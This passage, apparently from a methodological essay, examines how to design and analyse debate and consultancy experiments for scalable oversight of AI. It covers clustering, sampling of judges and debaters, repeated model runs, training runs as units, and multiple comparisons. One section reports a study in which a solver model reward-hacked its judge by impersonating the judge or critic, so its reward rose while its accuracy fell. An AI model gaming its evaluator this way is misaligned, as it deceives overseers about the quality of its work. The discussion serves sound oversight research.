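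Using the same questions, judges and debaters in both arms can reduce this a great deal. As in the paired design described earlier, a question's difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison, and so does the effect of a careless judge or of a debater who writes badly in either role. Variation in the *benefit* of debate doesn't cancel. If an opponent helps a lot on some questions and not at all on others, the average benefit still depends on which questions the team drew.

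Using the same questions in both arms changes their contribution to the variance of the difference from 2σ²Q/*q* to 2(1 − *r*)σ²Q/*q*, where *r* is the correlation between a question's effects in the two arms. Sharing judges and debaters shrinks their terms in the same way, each with its own correlation. Only more judgments reduce the remaining term, 2σ²E/*n*. The table uses the same *r* for questions, judges and debaters.

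| Correlation between arms | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no benefit from sharing) | 6.6 points | 18.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points | 13.9 points |
| 0.8 | 3.6 points | 10.2 points |
| 1 (debate helps everywhere equally) | 2.4 points | 6.6 points |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they use a significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With only ten debaters, and so nine degrees of freedom, the threshold should be 2.26.

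The paired design matches the two conditions only on questions. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is false when the same few judges and debaters appear in many pairs. Pairing the questions also doesn't increase the number of judges, so an experiment with five judges still has a sample of five judges.

Psychologists have disagreed about how much correction a balanced design still needs. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that researchers had misunderstood Clark's point. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary, they held that matching the words in each condition, or rotating them through the conditions, greatly reduces the bias, and that an ordinary test across participants is enough if the experimenter does this carefully.

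That is right about differences in difficulty, but the formula that Judd and colleagues give for a rotated design still contains the variation in the effect across stimuli, divided by the number of stimuli. Whether this matters depends on the subject. In the word-recognition data that Brysbaert and Stevens analysed, the variance of the effect across words was only about 1% of the variance of the words' average reaction times, so ignoring it there would do little harm.

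The effect of debate is probably less uniform. An honest opponent can expose a liar more easily when one quotation settles the matter than when the answer depends on the tone of a whole story. The effect also seems to vary between judges. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the New York data that separates each judge's general skill from their additional skill or weakness in a particular arm. Its estimates imply a correlation of about 0.63 between a judge's skill in human debates and in human consultancies. At that correlation, using the same judges in both arms would remove a little over half of the judge variance from the comparison. Estimates from so few judges are rough, but they give no reason to assume that debate helps every judge equally.

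### The New York experiment

The human arms of the New York experiment had 19 participants, who served as both judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. If they represent a larger population, it is one of practised arguers, and several of them knew the hypothesis. The result may not carry over to ordinary judges, and a larger sample of the same kind of people wouldn't show whether it does.

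Michael and colleagues usually had two or three participants read each story and argue the questions about it, while the others judged. This saved reading time, but it meant that sessions about the same story usually shared debaters. Based on the averages in the paper, the human debates covered about 107 questions from 54 stories, and the human consultancies about 61 questions from 51 stories. No participant judged more than one question about any story, so judges didn't carry knowledge of a story from one session to the next.

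The team began running debates in February 2023 but did not add the consultancy baseline until June. Participants joined and left in between, and some worked much faster than others. Everyone saw the correct answer after each session, and the group later met to discuss what had gone wrong. By the time those meetings became regular, the participants had plenty of practice with debates but were still learning how to handle consultancy.

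This could have biased the comparison in either direction. Some of the debates came from the first months, when the judges were new, which would make debate look worse than it is. But judges may also have done badly in consultancy because they hadn't yet learned how to question a lone consultant. One lesson from the meetings was to ask the consultant for evidence *against* the other answer, because a consultant who is lying can respond to a request for evidence supporting it by denying that any exists. Because consultancy started four months later than debate, no statistical correction can fully separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of timing.

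#### How close the result was

Debate's ten-point lead was only just significant. The published percentages fit 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. The error analysis supports these counts, since its percentages match whole numbers of mistakes out of 24 for debates and 25 for consultancies. A standard test on the counts gives p = 0.043, matching the published 0.04. Changing one debate verdict from right to wrong would raise p to 0.059, and changing one from wrong to right would lower it to 0.030. With the continuity correction, a common adjustment for small samples, the original counts give p = 0.063.

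The evidence for debate is about equally strong in all of these cases, but the difference would count as significant in only some of them. The number of debates is also slightly uncertain, because an appendix table lists 155 instead of 154. If the extra debate ended in a wrong verdict, including it would raise p to about 0.056.

If the sessions were independent, the experiment had the 46% power mentioned earlier, and the observed gap of 10.5 points was just above the 10.1 points needed for significance.

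#### Whether the sessions were independent

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes independence and that this assumption is not strictly true. If clustering raised the variance of the difference by just 7%, p would exceed 0.05. A correlation of 0.05 to 0.06 between sessions on the same story would be enough to do this, unless the two arms shared many stories, in which case part of the clustering effect would cancel out.

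To check for clustering, they compared the variance of correctness across all sessions with the average variance within each story. If the story strongly determined the outcome, sessions about the same story would mostly agree, and the variance within stories would be clearly lower than the overall variance. The variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall for human debates, and 0.19 within stories and 0.20 overall for human consultancies. They did the same for questions and concluded that neither the story nor the question had a clear influence on the outcome.

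The check is too weak to support much confidence because there were so few sessions per story. Debates averaged 2.87 and consultancies 1.88. If ρ were 0.2, the variance within stories would fall only from 0.13 to about 0.11. Even with three debates on each of 45 stories, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.025, as large as the fall it needs to detect. There were even fewer sessions per question, an average of 1.45 for debates. The data are compatible with no clustering and also with enough clustering to make the main result nonsignificant. However, having few sessions per story also limits how much clustering can inflate the variance. At ρ = 0.2, the design effect for the debates would be about 1.4, far below the 2.8 in the example with ten judgments per question.

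Their other check was a model with judge as a random effect, which allows for differences in judges' general skill and in how well each judge handles each arm. Debate was still ahead, with p = 0.0487. For a typical judge, the estimates correspond to about 86% accuracy in debates and 75% in consultancies. The check is useful because the mix of judges differed between the arms, but the model has no random effect for the question, the story or the debater.

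A few judges could move the result noticeably. The two best judges, both co-authors of the paper, were right in all 36 human debates they judged. Everyone else was right in 94 of 118, or 80%, so these two people raised the debate arm's accuracy by more than four points. It would be unfair to compare the 80% with the 74% for consultancy, because the best judges were excluded after looking at the results and only from the debate arm. Luck may explain part of their record, since a judge who is right 84% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right.

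The team's finding that human debates took fewer rounds than human consultancies (an average of 2.7 versus 4.0) is much less fragile. The difference is about five standard errors, so it would remain significant even if clustering tripled the variance. It could still be due to the consultancies' late start.

The experiment is therefore modest evidence that debate improves accuracy, and the p-value makes it look stronger than it is. *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023) makes the data available for a fuller analysis. The most useful reanalyses would add questions, stories and debaters to the model, and compare the consultancies only with debates from June onwards. Each would probably widen the confidence interval.

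New samples would help more than a new analysis of the old ones. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2014) argues that a replication should draw a new but comparable sample of stimuli as well as participants. Khan and colleagues found a matching ten-point gap with new judges and new debaters but the same kind of science-fiction questions, so their result supports the claim about judges better than the claim about questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a lead of 4 to 10% for debate over consultancy when people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate was therefore still ahead on a different population of questions, though in some cases by much less.

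### Assigning questions, judges and debaters

An experimenter who starts from these problems can avoid most of them through the schedule, often at no extra cost.

A good schedule uses many questions, with few judgments on each, and as many judges and debaters as the team can train. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a note on design traditions in psychology, concludes that adding people increases power more than adding trials per person. In a small pilot, the number of judges can quickly limit precision. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two later pilots of debate on computer code, each with five judges and ten sessions per arm. With the invented judge component of 0.01, five judges would add 4.5 points to the standard error of each arm however many sessions they completed. The five had also worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues, so they were not a new sample of judges,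 but reusing them was reasonable for a pilot because experienced judges need less instruction.

The debate and consultancy arms should run over the same weeks, with each judge doing both in random order. Practice, fatigue and changes of staff then affect both arms about equally. If the team adds a new baseline halfway through, it should collect new debates at the same time and compare the baseline with those. The earlier debates can still help estimate how much questions and judges vary.

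#### Rotating the judges

Each judge should serve in both arms and each question should appear in both, but no judge should see the same question twice. Judd and colleagues call the standard solution a counterbalanced design. The experimenter divides the judges into two groups and the questions into two sets:

| | Question set 1 | Question set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge group A | debate | consultancy |
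| Judge group B | consultancy | debate |

With 20 judges and 50 questions, this design gives 1,000 sessions, 500 per arm. Every judge decides 25 debates and 25 consultancies, and every question receives ten judgments in each arm. If group A happens to have the better judges or set 1 the harder questions, accuracy rises or falls in both arms.

When questions depend on a hidden text, each judge must get only one question per text, as in New York. A set of 50 stories therefore allows at most 50 sessions per judge.

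In the table's design, every judge decides every question, so the experiment uses few questions and runs many sessions on each. Judd and colleagues describe a variation that divides the experiment into separate blocks, each with its own participants and stimuli. The 20 judges could form five blocks of four, with 50 different stories for each block. The number of sessions would stay at 1,000, but they would cover 250 stories, with two debates and two consultancies on each. The questions would then contribute a fifth as much to each arm's variance. Debaters would have to read five times as many stories, so the choice depends on how their reading time compares with the length of a session.

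#### Balancing the debaters

Debaters need to be assigned as carefully as judges. Each should work in both arms, face varied opponents, and defend the correct answer half the time. Suppose a strong debater regularly faces a weak one, and judges are right in 95% of debates when the strong debater defends the correct answer and 65% when the weak one does. If each defends it equally often, the judges' average accuracy is 80%. If the strong debater happens to defend it in 60% of the debates, the average rises to 83%, even though the protocol hasn't changed.

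The most exact remedy is to run every question twice, with the debaters swapping sides and a different judge deciding. Human debaters, however, will know their opponent's best quotations by the second debate, so a team using them can instead have each pair swap sides from one question to the next. The experimenter should also vary which answer appears first on the judge's screen, in case judges favour answers in one position.

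In consultancy, the consultant should defend the wrong answer in exactly half the sessions. Tossing a coin for each session gives half only on average. In the New York experiment, judges were right in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant defended the wrong answer. If the split was even, the overall 74% implies that they were right in about 88% of the sessions where the consultant defended the right one. With that difference, a fixed split would remove about a tenth of the variance of the consultancy arm, provided the analysis accounts for the consultant's role. The split should also be even for each judge, but the judge must not be able to use it to work out which side the consultant was assigned in the last few sessions.

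#### Recording the sessions

Every row of the data should identify the question, the source text, the judge, each debater, the side each debater took and the date. The analysis can then include random effects for questions, judges and debaters, and let the benefit of debate vary across them where the data allow it. Judd and colleagues warn that the model has to match the design. Some researchers analyse crossed samples as though each participant had a separate set of stimuli, which ignores the differences between stimuli and brings back the false positives that Clark objected to. The same error in a debate experiment would be to treat each judge's questions as a separate set when all the judges decided the same 50.

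Even with the right model, a very small sample, such as three debaters, contains almost no information about how much debaters differ, and the software may estimate the variance between them as zero. A reader could mistake that zero for evidence that the choice of debater makes no difference. The team should describe its result as applying only to those three debaters, or recruit more before the experiment begins.

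## What more runs add when judges and debaters are language models

Language models make it practical to collect many judgments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used about five million model calls on nine sets of 128 questions, or more than 4,000 per question. A model judge also keeps no memory between sessions, so unlike a human judge, it can fairly decide the same question in both arms.

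Doubling the number of judgments doesn't add questions, judge models or training runs, all of which remain scarce. The questions must have known answers but be too hard for the judge to solve alone. There are only so many distinct judge models. If the experiment trains its debaters, each training run takes a great deal of computing.

### Running the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right verdict in one run and a wrong one in the next. Let a team put *Q* questions through debate *K* times each. σ²B is the variance between questions, which reflects how much they differ in difficulty, and σ²W is the average variance between runs of the same question. The variance of the mean accuracy is

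(σ²B + σ²W/*K*) / *Q*

Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second. The table uses 100 questions and sets both variances at 0.10, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%. The last column shows the result for the same number of judgments if each used a new question.

| Runs per question | Judgments | Standard error with 100 questions | Standard error with a new question each time |
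|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 200 | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |

With 100 questions, the standard error cannot fall below 3.2 points, however many times each question is run. Judging 200 questions once each lowers it to about that level.

Ten runs per question can still be a sensible choice. With the intraclass correlation of 0.5 in this example, the cost formula from the previous section gives ten as the best number of runs if preparing a question costs 100 times as much as running it once.

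Repeating the whole debate reduces the standard error more than repeating only the judge's verdict. Ten verdicts on one transcript average out the judge's randomness but not that of the debaters, who may have missed the best argument in that debate. If the debate contributes 0.06 to the within-question variance and the judge contributes 0.04, ten verdicts on one transcript per question give a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.3 for ten fresh debates.

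Rewording a question doesn't make it a new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question, so its analysis resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

### Error bars for model evaluations

The standard reference for this kind of calculation is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic. Like Clark, Miller treats a test's items as a random sample from a much larger population.

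For repeated runs, he advises averaging each question's results, then calculating the standard error across those averages. He recommends choosing *K* large enough that σ²W/*K* is much smaller than σ²B, because more runs beyond that point hardly help.

If the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, a team can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer instead of collecting repeated verdicts. This removes the judge's randomness in a single call. Miller warns against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, for the same purpose. At temperature zero, a judge is right every time on a question it would have got right in 60% of runs, and wrong every time on one it would have got right in 40%. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total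 variance of a single run at the normal setting, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

#### Clusters and pairs

Questions about the same passage need *clustered* standard errors. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the calculation multiplies their deviations from the average score, then adds these products to the ordinary variance. Like the design effect, this accounts for correlation within clusters.

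On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44. A 95% interval calculated from the ordinary error would contain the true value only about half the time. In debate experiments, each cluster should usually be a source text with all its questions, runs and answer orders.

To compare two arms, Miller recommends a paired analysis. His sample-size formula, which allows for repeated runs, is, for 80% power at the 5% level,

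*Q* = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²A/*K*A + σ²C/*K*C) / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the arms. The two arms have within-question variances σ²A and σ²C and use *K*A and *K*C runs per question.

Repeated runs often help more in a paired comparison of two arms than in estimating one arm's accuracy. They reduce random variation but not variation in question difficulty, much of which pairing removes. In the example with 100 questions, if the questions' true accuracies in the two arms have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.9 points with one run per arm to 2.4 with ten, and more runs can't bring it below 2.0. In Miller's example, with 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

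Many debate experiments compare more than two protocols. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method to several language models by using a mixed-effects model, which estimates all the differences together. Unlike Miller's calculation, the extension assumes that questions are equally similar within every cluster, so the paper suggests running both as a check.

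#### Small samples

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of a large enough sample is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that samples of a few hundred questions or fewer are often too small. They simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which Miller considers unnecessary in simple cases, and clustered intervals also fell short of 95%.

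The usual formula fails most obviously when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a judge gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent right-or-wrong results, runs from about 84% to 100%. For clustered data they prefer Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior assumption about the accuracy.

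Their advice takes almost no effort to follow, but at 100 questions the shortfall they found is small compared with the error from ignoring clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### One judge model is a sample of one

A team that collects 100,000 verdicts from one model has a sample of one judge. In the variance formula for three crossed samples, the judges contribute σ²J/*j*, where *j*, the number of judges, is 1. More verdicts make the estimate for that judge more precise, but they contain no information about how much judge models differ, so the confidence interval leaves that variation out.

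An experiment by Elasky and colleagues shows how large the omission can be. They kept the same transcripts of debates and consultancies about 976 programming problems and changed only the judge, from Qwen3.5-35B to the larger Qwen3.5-122B. They scored verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points (95% interval 10.5 to 17.8) to 3.3 points (0.8 to 5.8).

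The two intervals don't overlap, although the problems and arguments were the same. Each interval is reasonable for its own judge. The larger model was better at evaluating answers without a critic, so its consultancy score was 11 points higher, while its debate score was almost the same. Simplifying the first judge's instructions also cut debate's lead over consultancy, from 14.0 points to 7.3. The result therefore also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, and most experiments test only one wording.

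Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment tested four judge models on questions without a hidden text, comparing judging a debate with answering the question directly. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. A team that used only one of these judges could have reported a clear result that conflicted with the result from another.

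An analysis that generalises to new models has to treat models as the units. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge, and debate's leads were 14.0, 14.0, 15.7, 1.4 and −0.2 points, an average of 9.0. A standard calculation with five data points gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 19, even though three of the leads are each well beyond chance. The calculation is crude because the pairings were not a random sample and two of them share a model. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation of the split a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

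A narrower claim is again enough for a developer who plans to use one particular judge model. But that claim applies only until the developer replaces the judge, and companies have since replaced all four models used as judges in 2024.

Adding judges from the same company may not help much either. In the 2024 experiment, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models favour arguments from their own family. If so, two Gemini judges share a bias and provide less evidence than two independent judges would. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but not weaker models, so verdicts from any set of models can at most suggest which variants are worth testing on people.

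### Training runs as the unit

Some experiments use debate to train models and test whether one training procedure produces better models than another. Each run of a procedure produces one model, and two runs with identical settings can produce different models because chance affects which examples the model sees together and which answers it tries. Testing a trained model on 10,000 more questions gives a more precise estimate of that model's performance, but doesn't show what a second run would have produced. For a claim about debate training, the sample size is therefore the number of independent runs.

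Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In the baseline, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read each solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. The same model learned both roles, while the judge stayed fixed.

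The team ran the baseline three times with different random seeds. It ran debate four times, but with different settings each time. Three of these runs limited the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words respectively, and the fourth used a different prompt. In one more run, the team rewarded the solver directly from the answer key to estimate how well training could work with perfect judging.

#### The two-point gain

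Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. To do this, they found the best stretch of each run, pooled the answers from those stretches within each group, and treated every answer as an independent trial.

They acknowledge that this makes the figure overconfident, because the pool contains several answers to the same problem. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the gap. If the true standard error were twice as large, the same calculation would give about 93%. They suggest averaging the answers to each problem first, which would deal with the repeated problems but still ignore variation between runs.

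With three baseline runs and four debate runs, an exact two-sided rank test can't produce a p-value below 0.057, even if every debate run beats every baseline run. One more baseline run would have lowered that limit to 0.029. A t-test on the run averages can give a smaller p-value, but it assumes that run results are normally distributed, and seven runs are too few to confirm that. If runs of the same procedure differ by a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), detecting a two-point gain with 80% power takes about ten runs of each procedure.

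The debate and baseline runs also differed in more than the critic. Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions. Choosing each run's best stretch from the held-out results also favours stretches that scored well by chance. This could help debate slightly more, because its accuracy stays near the peak for longer, leaving more stretches to choose from.

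The paper's claim that debate recovered 45% of the gap to training with the answer key is even weaker, because the answer-key result comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were at the lower end of its published interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap.

#### What happened after the peak

The more convincing result concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem. As the baseline runs continued, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. By about 60% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or the critic in almost every solution. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer. Kenton and colleagues found similar dynamics across the debate runs with different word limits. A few runs are much better evidence for an effect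 this large than for a two-point gain.

Those runs show mainly that the result doesn't depend on one lucky seed. Other versions of debate training may behave differently. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, which used a different model and easier problems. Accuracy rose in that experiment, but exploitation of the judge got worse. A claim about debate training in general would need runs with several starting models, judges and sets of rules.

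### Four designs compared

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. They replaced accuracy with a measure of how much better an AI system scores with the judge when arguing for the true answer than when arguing for the false one. This measure runs from −2 to 2, and a high value means the protocol rewards honesty.

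| | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9 tasks, 128 each | 100 arithmetic problems | 976 code, 120 logic | Competition-style mathematics, half held out |
| Judge models | 4 | 1 | 5, one per pairing | 1 |
| Debater models | Mainly 1 | 3, in 5 set-ups | 5, one per pairing | 1 starting model |
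| Repeats or training runs | Most questions twice, with answer order reversed | One run arguing each side | One verdict per question and protocol | 4 debate, 3 baseline, 1 with answer key |
| What the error bars cover | Choice of questions | None in the table of scores | Choice of questions | Individual answers, treated as independent |
| Main difference | Debate ahead of consultancy on all 9 tasks | Debate 1.37 to 1.42, consultancy 0.28 to 0.37 | Debate ahead by 14 to 16 points in 3 pairings, no clear difference in 2 | Peak accuracy 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without |
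| Generalisation the sample supports | New questions from these datasets, with these models | New arithmetic problems, with this judge | New problems of the same kind, for each pairing separately | New runs of this procedure, for the large late difference |

Kenton and colleagues (2024) calculated their error bars the way Miller recommends. They averaged the two answer orders for each question first, so the repeats didn't inflate the sample size. Reversing the order left average accuracy about the same and reduced its variance only a little, as the formula for repeated runs predicts when questions differ a lot in difficulty.

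That experiment also gives some evidence about new tasks, while the other three give hardly any. If debate and consultancy were equally good, all nine tasks would favour the same protocol in only about one in 256 experiments. The tasks are not fully independent, because one dataset of difficult science questions appears twice, once with an expert explanation that only the debaters can see. The consistency is still impressive, though Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

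In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the number of problems determined how precise each result was. They used a *paired bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new set of problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates debate's lead each time. Two pairings showed a lead of 14.0 points, but the interval was 10.5 to 17.8 for the one tested on 976 programming problems and 6.1 to 22.7 for the one tested on 120 logic puzzles. Given Bowyer and colleagues' results, the second interval is probably a little too narrow, but widening it slightly would still leave it well above zero.

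Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their experiment small and demonstrative. The difference between debate and consultancy is large enough that 100 problems probably establish it for this judge. Debate's advantage over the judge answering alone is much smaller. Judging by the scores, debate raised the judge's average probability for the correct answer from about 81% to about 85%. If the gain on individual problems has a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gain is 2.5 points, and chance could explain the improvement.

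They also report that more persuasive debaters made honesty more rewarding, and suggest that debate may keep working as models improve. Their evidence is a trend across five debater set-ups built from three models, two of which appear both with and without a calculator. The sample size for this claim is the number of debaters, so adding more arithmetic problems would not increase it.

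## How testing many variants produces false findings

The sample sizes so far give one comparison a good chance of detecting a true difference. They do nothing about the 5% chance that a useless variant looks significant, and a team that tests many variants takes that chance each time. If no variant makes a difference, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With *m* independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore

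1 − 0.95ᵐ

| Useless variants tested | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 40 | 87% | 2 |

Half of these false positives would show the variant doing worse than the baseline. A team that looks only for improvements still has a 40% chance of finding a false one among 20 variants.

The formula uses the number of tests, which can exceed the number of variants because a team can run several tests on each variant. *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a researcher who measures children on five skills. If the five measures were independent, a useless teaching method would have a 23% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them.

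### How many of the findings are false

*Error control*, another textbook chapter, explains that how far a team can trust its significant results depends not only on the significance level but also on the power and the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a team tests 40 variants and four of them help. On average, the other 36 produce 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false positives. With 50% power, the team detects an average of two of the four helpful variants, so nearly half of its significant results are false.

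| Helpful variants among the 40 | Power | True findings | False findings | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 47% |
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 71% |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 1.0 | 6% |

Raising power from 50% to 80% takes about twice as many judgments, and it adds 1.2 true findings but removes none of the false ones. If the team ignores variants that look worse than the baseline, it discards half of the false positives, and the share of findings that are false falls to 31% at 50% power and 22% at 80%.

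Nobody knows beforehand how many variants help, and the bottom two rows show how much this matters. A p-value of 0.04 is fairly convincing for a kind of change that usually works, but weak evidence for one that rarely does. Many variants of debate probably have some tiny effect, so few null hypotheses are exactly true. If so, the main danger is that a team overestimates a negligible gain.

### Why the best variant looks better than it is

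A team can also mislead itself without running a significance test, by picking the variant with the highest score. Suppose 20 variants are identical, with a true accuracy of 75%, and each gets 150 judgments. The standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 150), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 6.6 points too high on average. The team would report an accuracy of nearly 82%, but retesting that variant would give 75% on average.

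Each of the 20 scores was an unbiased estimate on its own, but the team used them to choose the best variant, and the highest of many scores tends to be too high. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of variants, from 4.1 points for the best of five to 7.6 for the best of 40. Collecting 600 judgments per variant instead of 150 halves it. Judging every variant on the same questions (a paired design) also helps.

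Real differences between variants only partly solve the problem. If true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of two points, the top-scoring of 20 variants will appear about 7.6 points more accurate than the average variant but will actually be only about 1.8 points more accurate. Choosing it is still sensible because it is the best guess available, but the team needs new data to learn how good it is.

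### How a low baseline makes every variant look good

Teams usually compare all their variants with one baseline. Suppose the 20 identical variants share a consultancy baseline of 150 judgments, and its true accuracy is also 75%. The baseline will score 70% or less by chance in about one experiment in 13.

If the consultancy arm scores exactly 70%, about 18 of the 20 debate variants will beat it. Each variant has a 9% chance of a significant lead instead of the intended 2.5%, and the chance that at least one reaches significance is about 84%. The 18 leads all depend on the same consultancy arm, which scored low by chance, but a reader may mistake them for 18 separate confirmations that debate works.

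Because the comparisons share a baseline, they are not independent, and the formula at the start of this section is not exact. With 20 useless variants and a shared baseline of the same size as each variant's arm, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 64% to about 42%. The average number of false positives per experiment is still one, so experiments that have any will have about 2.4 on average. A baseline that scores low by chance can make several useless variants look effective at once, while one that scores high by chance can hide variants that work. Putting more judgments into the baseline arm reduces both errors.

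### Tests that nobody counts

These calculations need a value for *m*, which a team may not know. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) use the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the decisions about collecting and analysing data that researchers often leave open until they have seen some results. For each scenario, they simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect and 20 observations per condition, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

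| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to control for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also used such freedoms on real data to produce the impossible finding that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than listening to another song did (p = 0.040).

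Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the multiple testing problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. Suppose a team expects interactive debate to help, finds no overall benefit, and notices that trained judges did better with interactive debate. The team then tests the trained judges alone, reasoning that untrained judges don't know what to ask. If the untrained judges had done better, the team could have tested them alone instead, reasoning that they had more to gain. Either test would be sensible, and the team runs only one, but its p-value is valid only if the team would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

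A p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how the team would have analysed those data. This means a team can be criticised for analyses it never ran, which Gelman and Loken accept is somewhat paradoxical. They add that the problem is small when true differences and samples are large and measurements are precise, but few debate experiments meet those conditions.

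#### Where the choices arise in a debate experiment

Subgroup analyses are the most obvious source of false findings. If a team tests all its judges together and then each of two equal groups, a variant with no effect produces at least one significant result about 11.5% of the time. Teams sometimes also use the data to decide which sessions to include in a subgroup analysis. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares weaker with stronger judges for only one of its two pairs of expert models, because the judges used with the other pair did not differ significantly in ability. That is a good reason, but the team could only know it after seeing the judges' scores.

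A debate session also yields several outcomes: a verdict, a probability, a change from the judge's first guess, and a number of rounds. If a team finds no effect on accuracy, it might find one on the Brier score, and it can fairly say that the Brier score uses more information. The team may also decide to exclude judges who were sure of their answer at the start, on the grounds that they are too stubborn to be informative, and then has to pick a cut-off. Excluding everyone above 70% confidence and excluding everyone above 80% are equally defensible, but can give different p-values.

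Filters on judges and questions are harder to notice because they feel like quality control. Suppose debate does worse than expected, so the team checks the session times and finds a judge who spent two minutes on each debate. Removing that judge may be right, but the team might not have checked if debate had won. The team might also reread the questions that debate judges got wrong and find four with doubtful official answers. If debate had 80 correct verdicts out of 100, dropping those four raises its accuracy to 83.3%. Checking the correct verdicts as carefully might have turned up doubtful answers there too.

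Gelman and Loken describe a real case of this kind, a study of men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth. Its main result was not significant for the American participants until the researchers removed two survey items that had proved unreliable in that group.

With model judges, the prompt is probably the easiest thing to change. A team might read some transcripts, see that the judge ignores quotations, rewrite the instructions and run everything again. Debate then has a second chance to come out ahead, and the team treats the first run as debugging and doesn't report it. Changing the prompt can have a large effect. In the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues, simpler instructions for the judge halved debate's lead.

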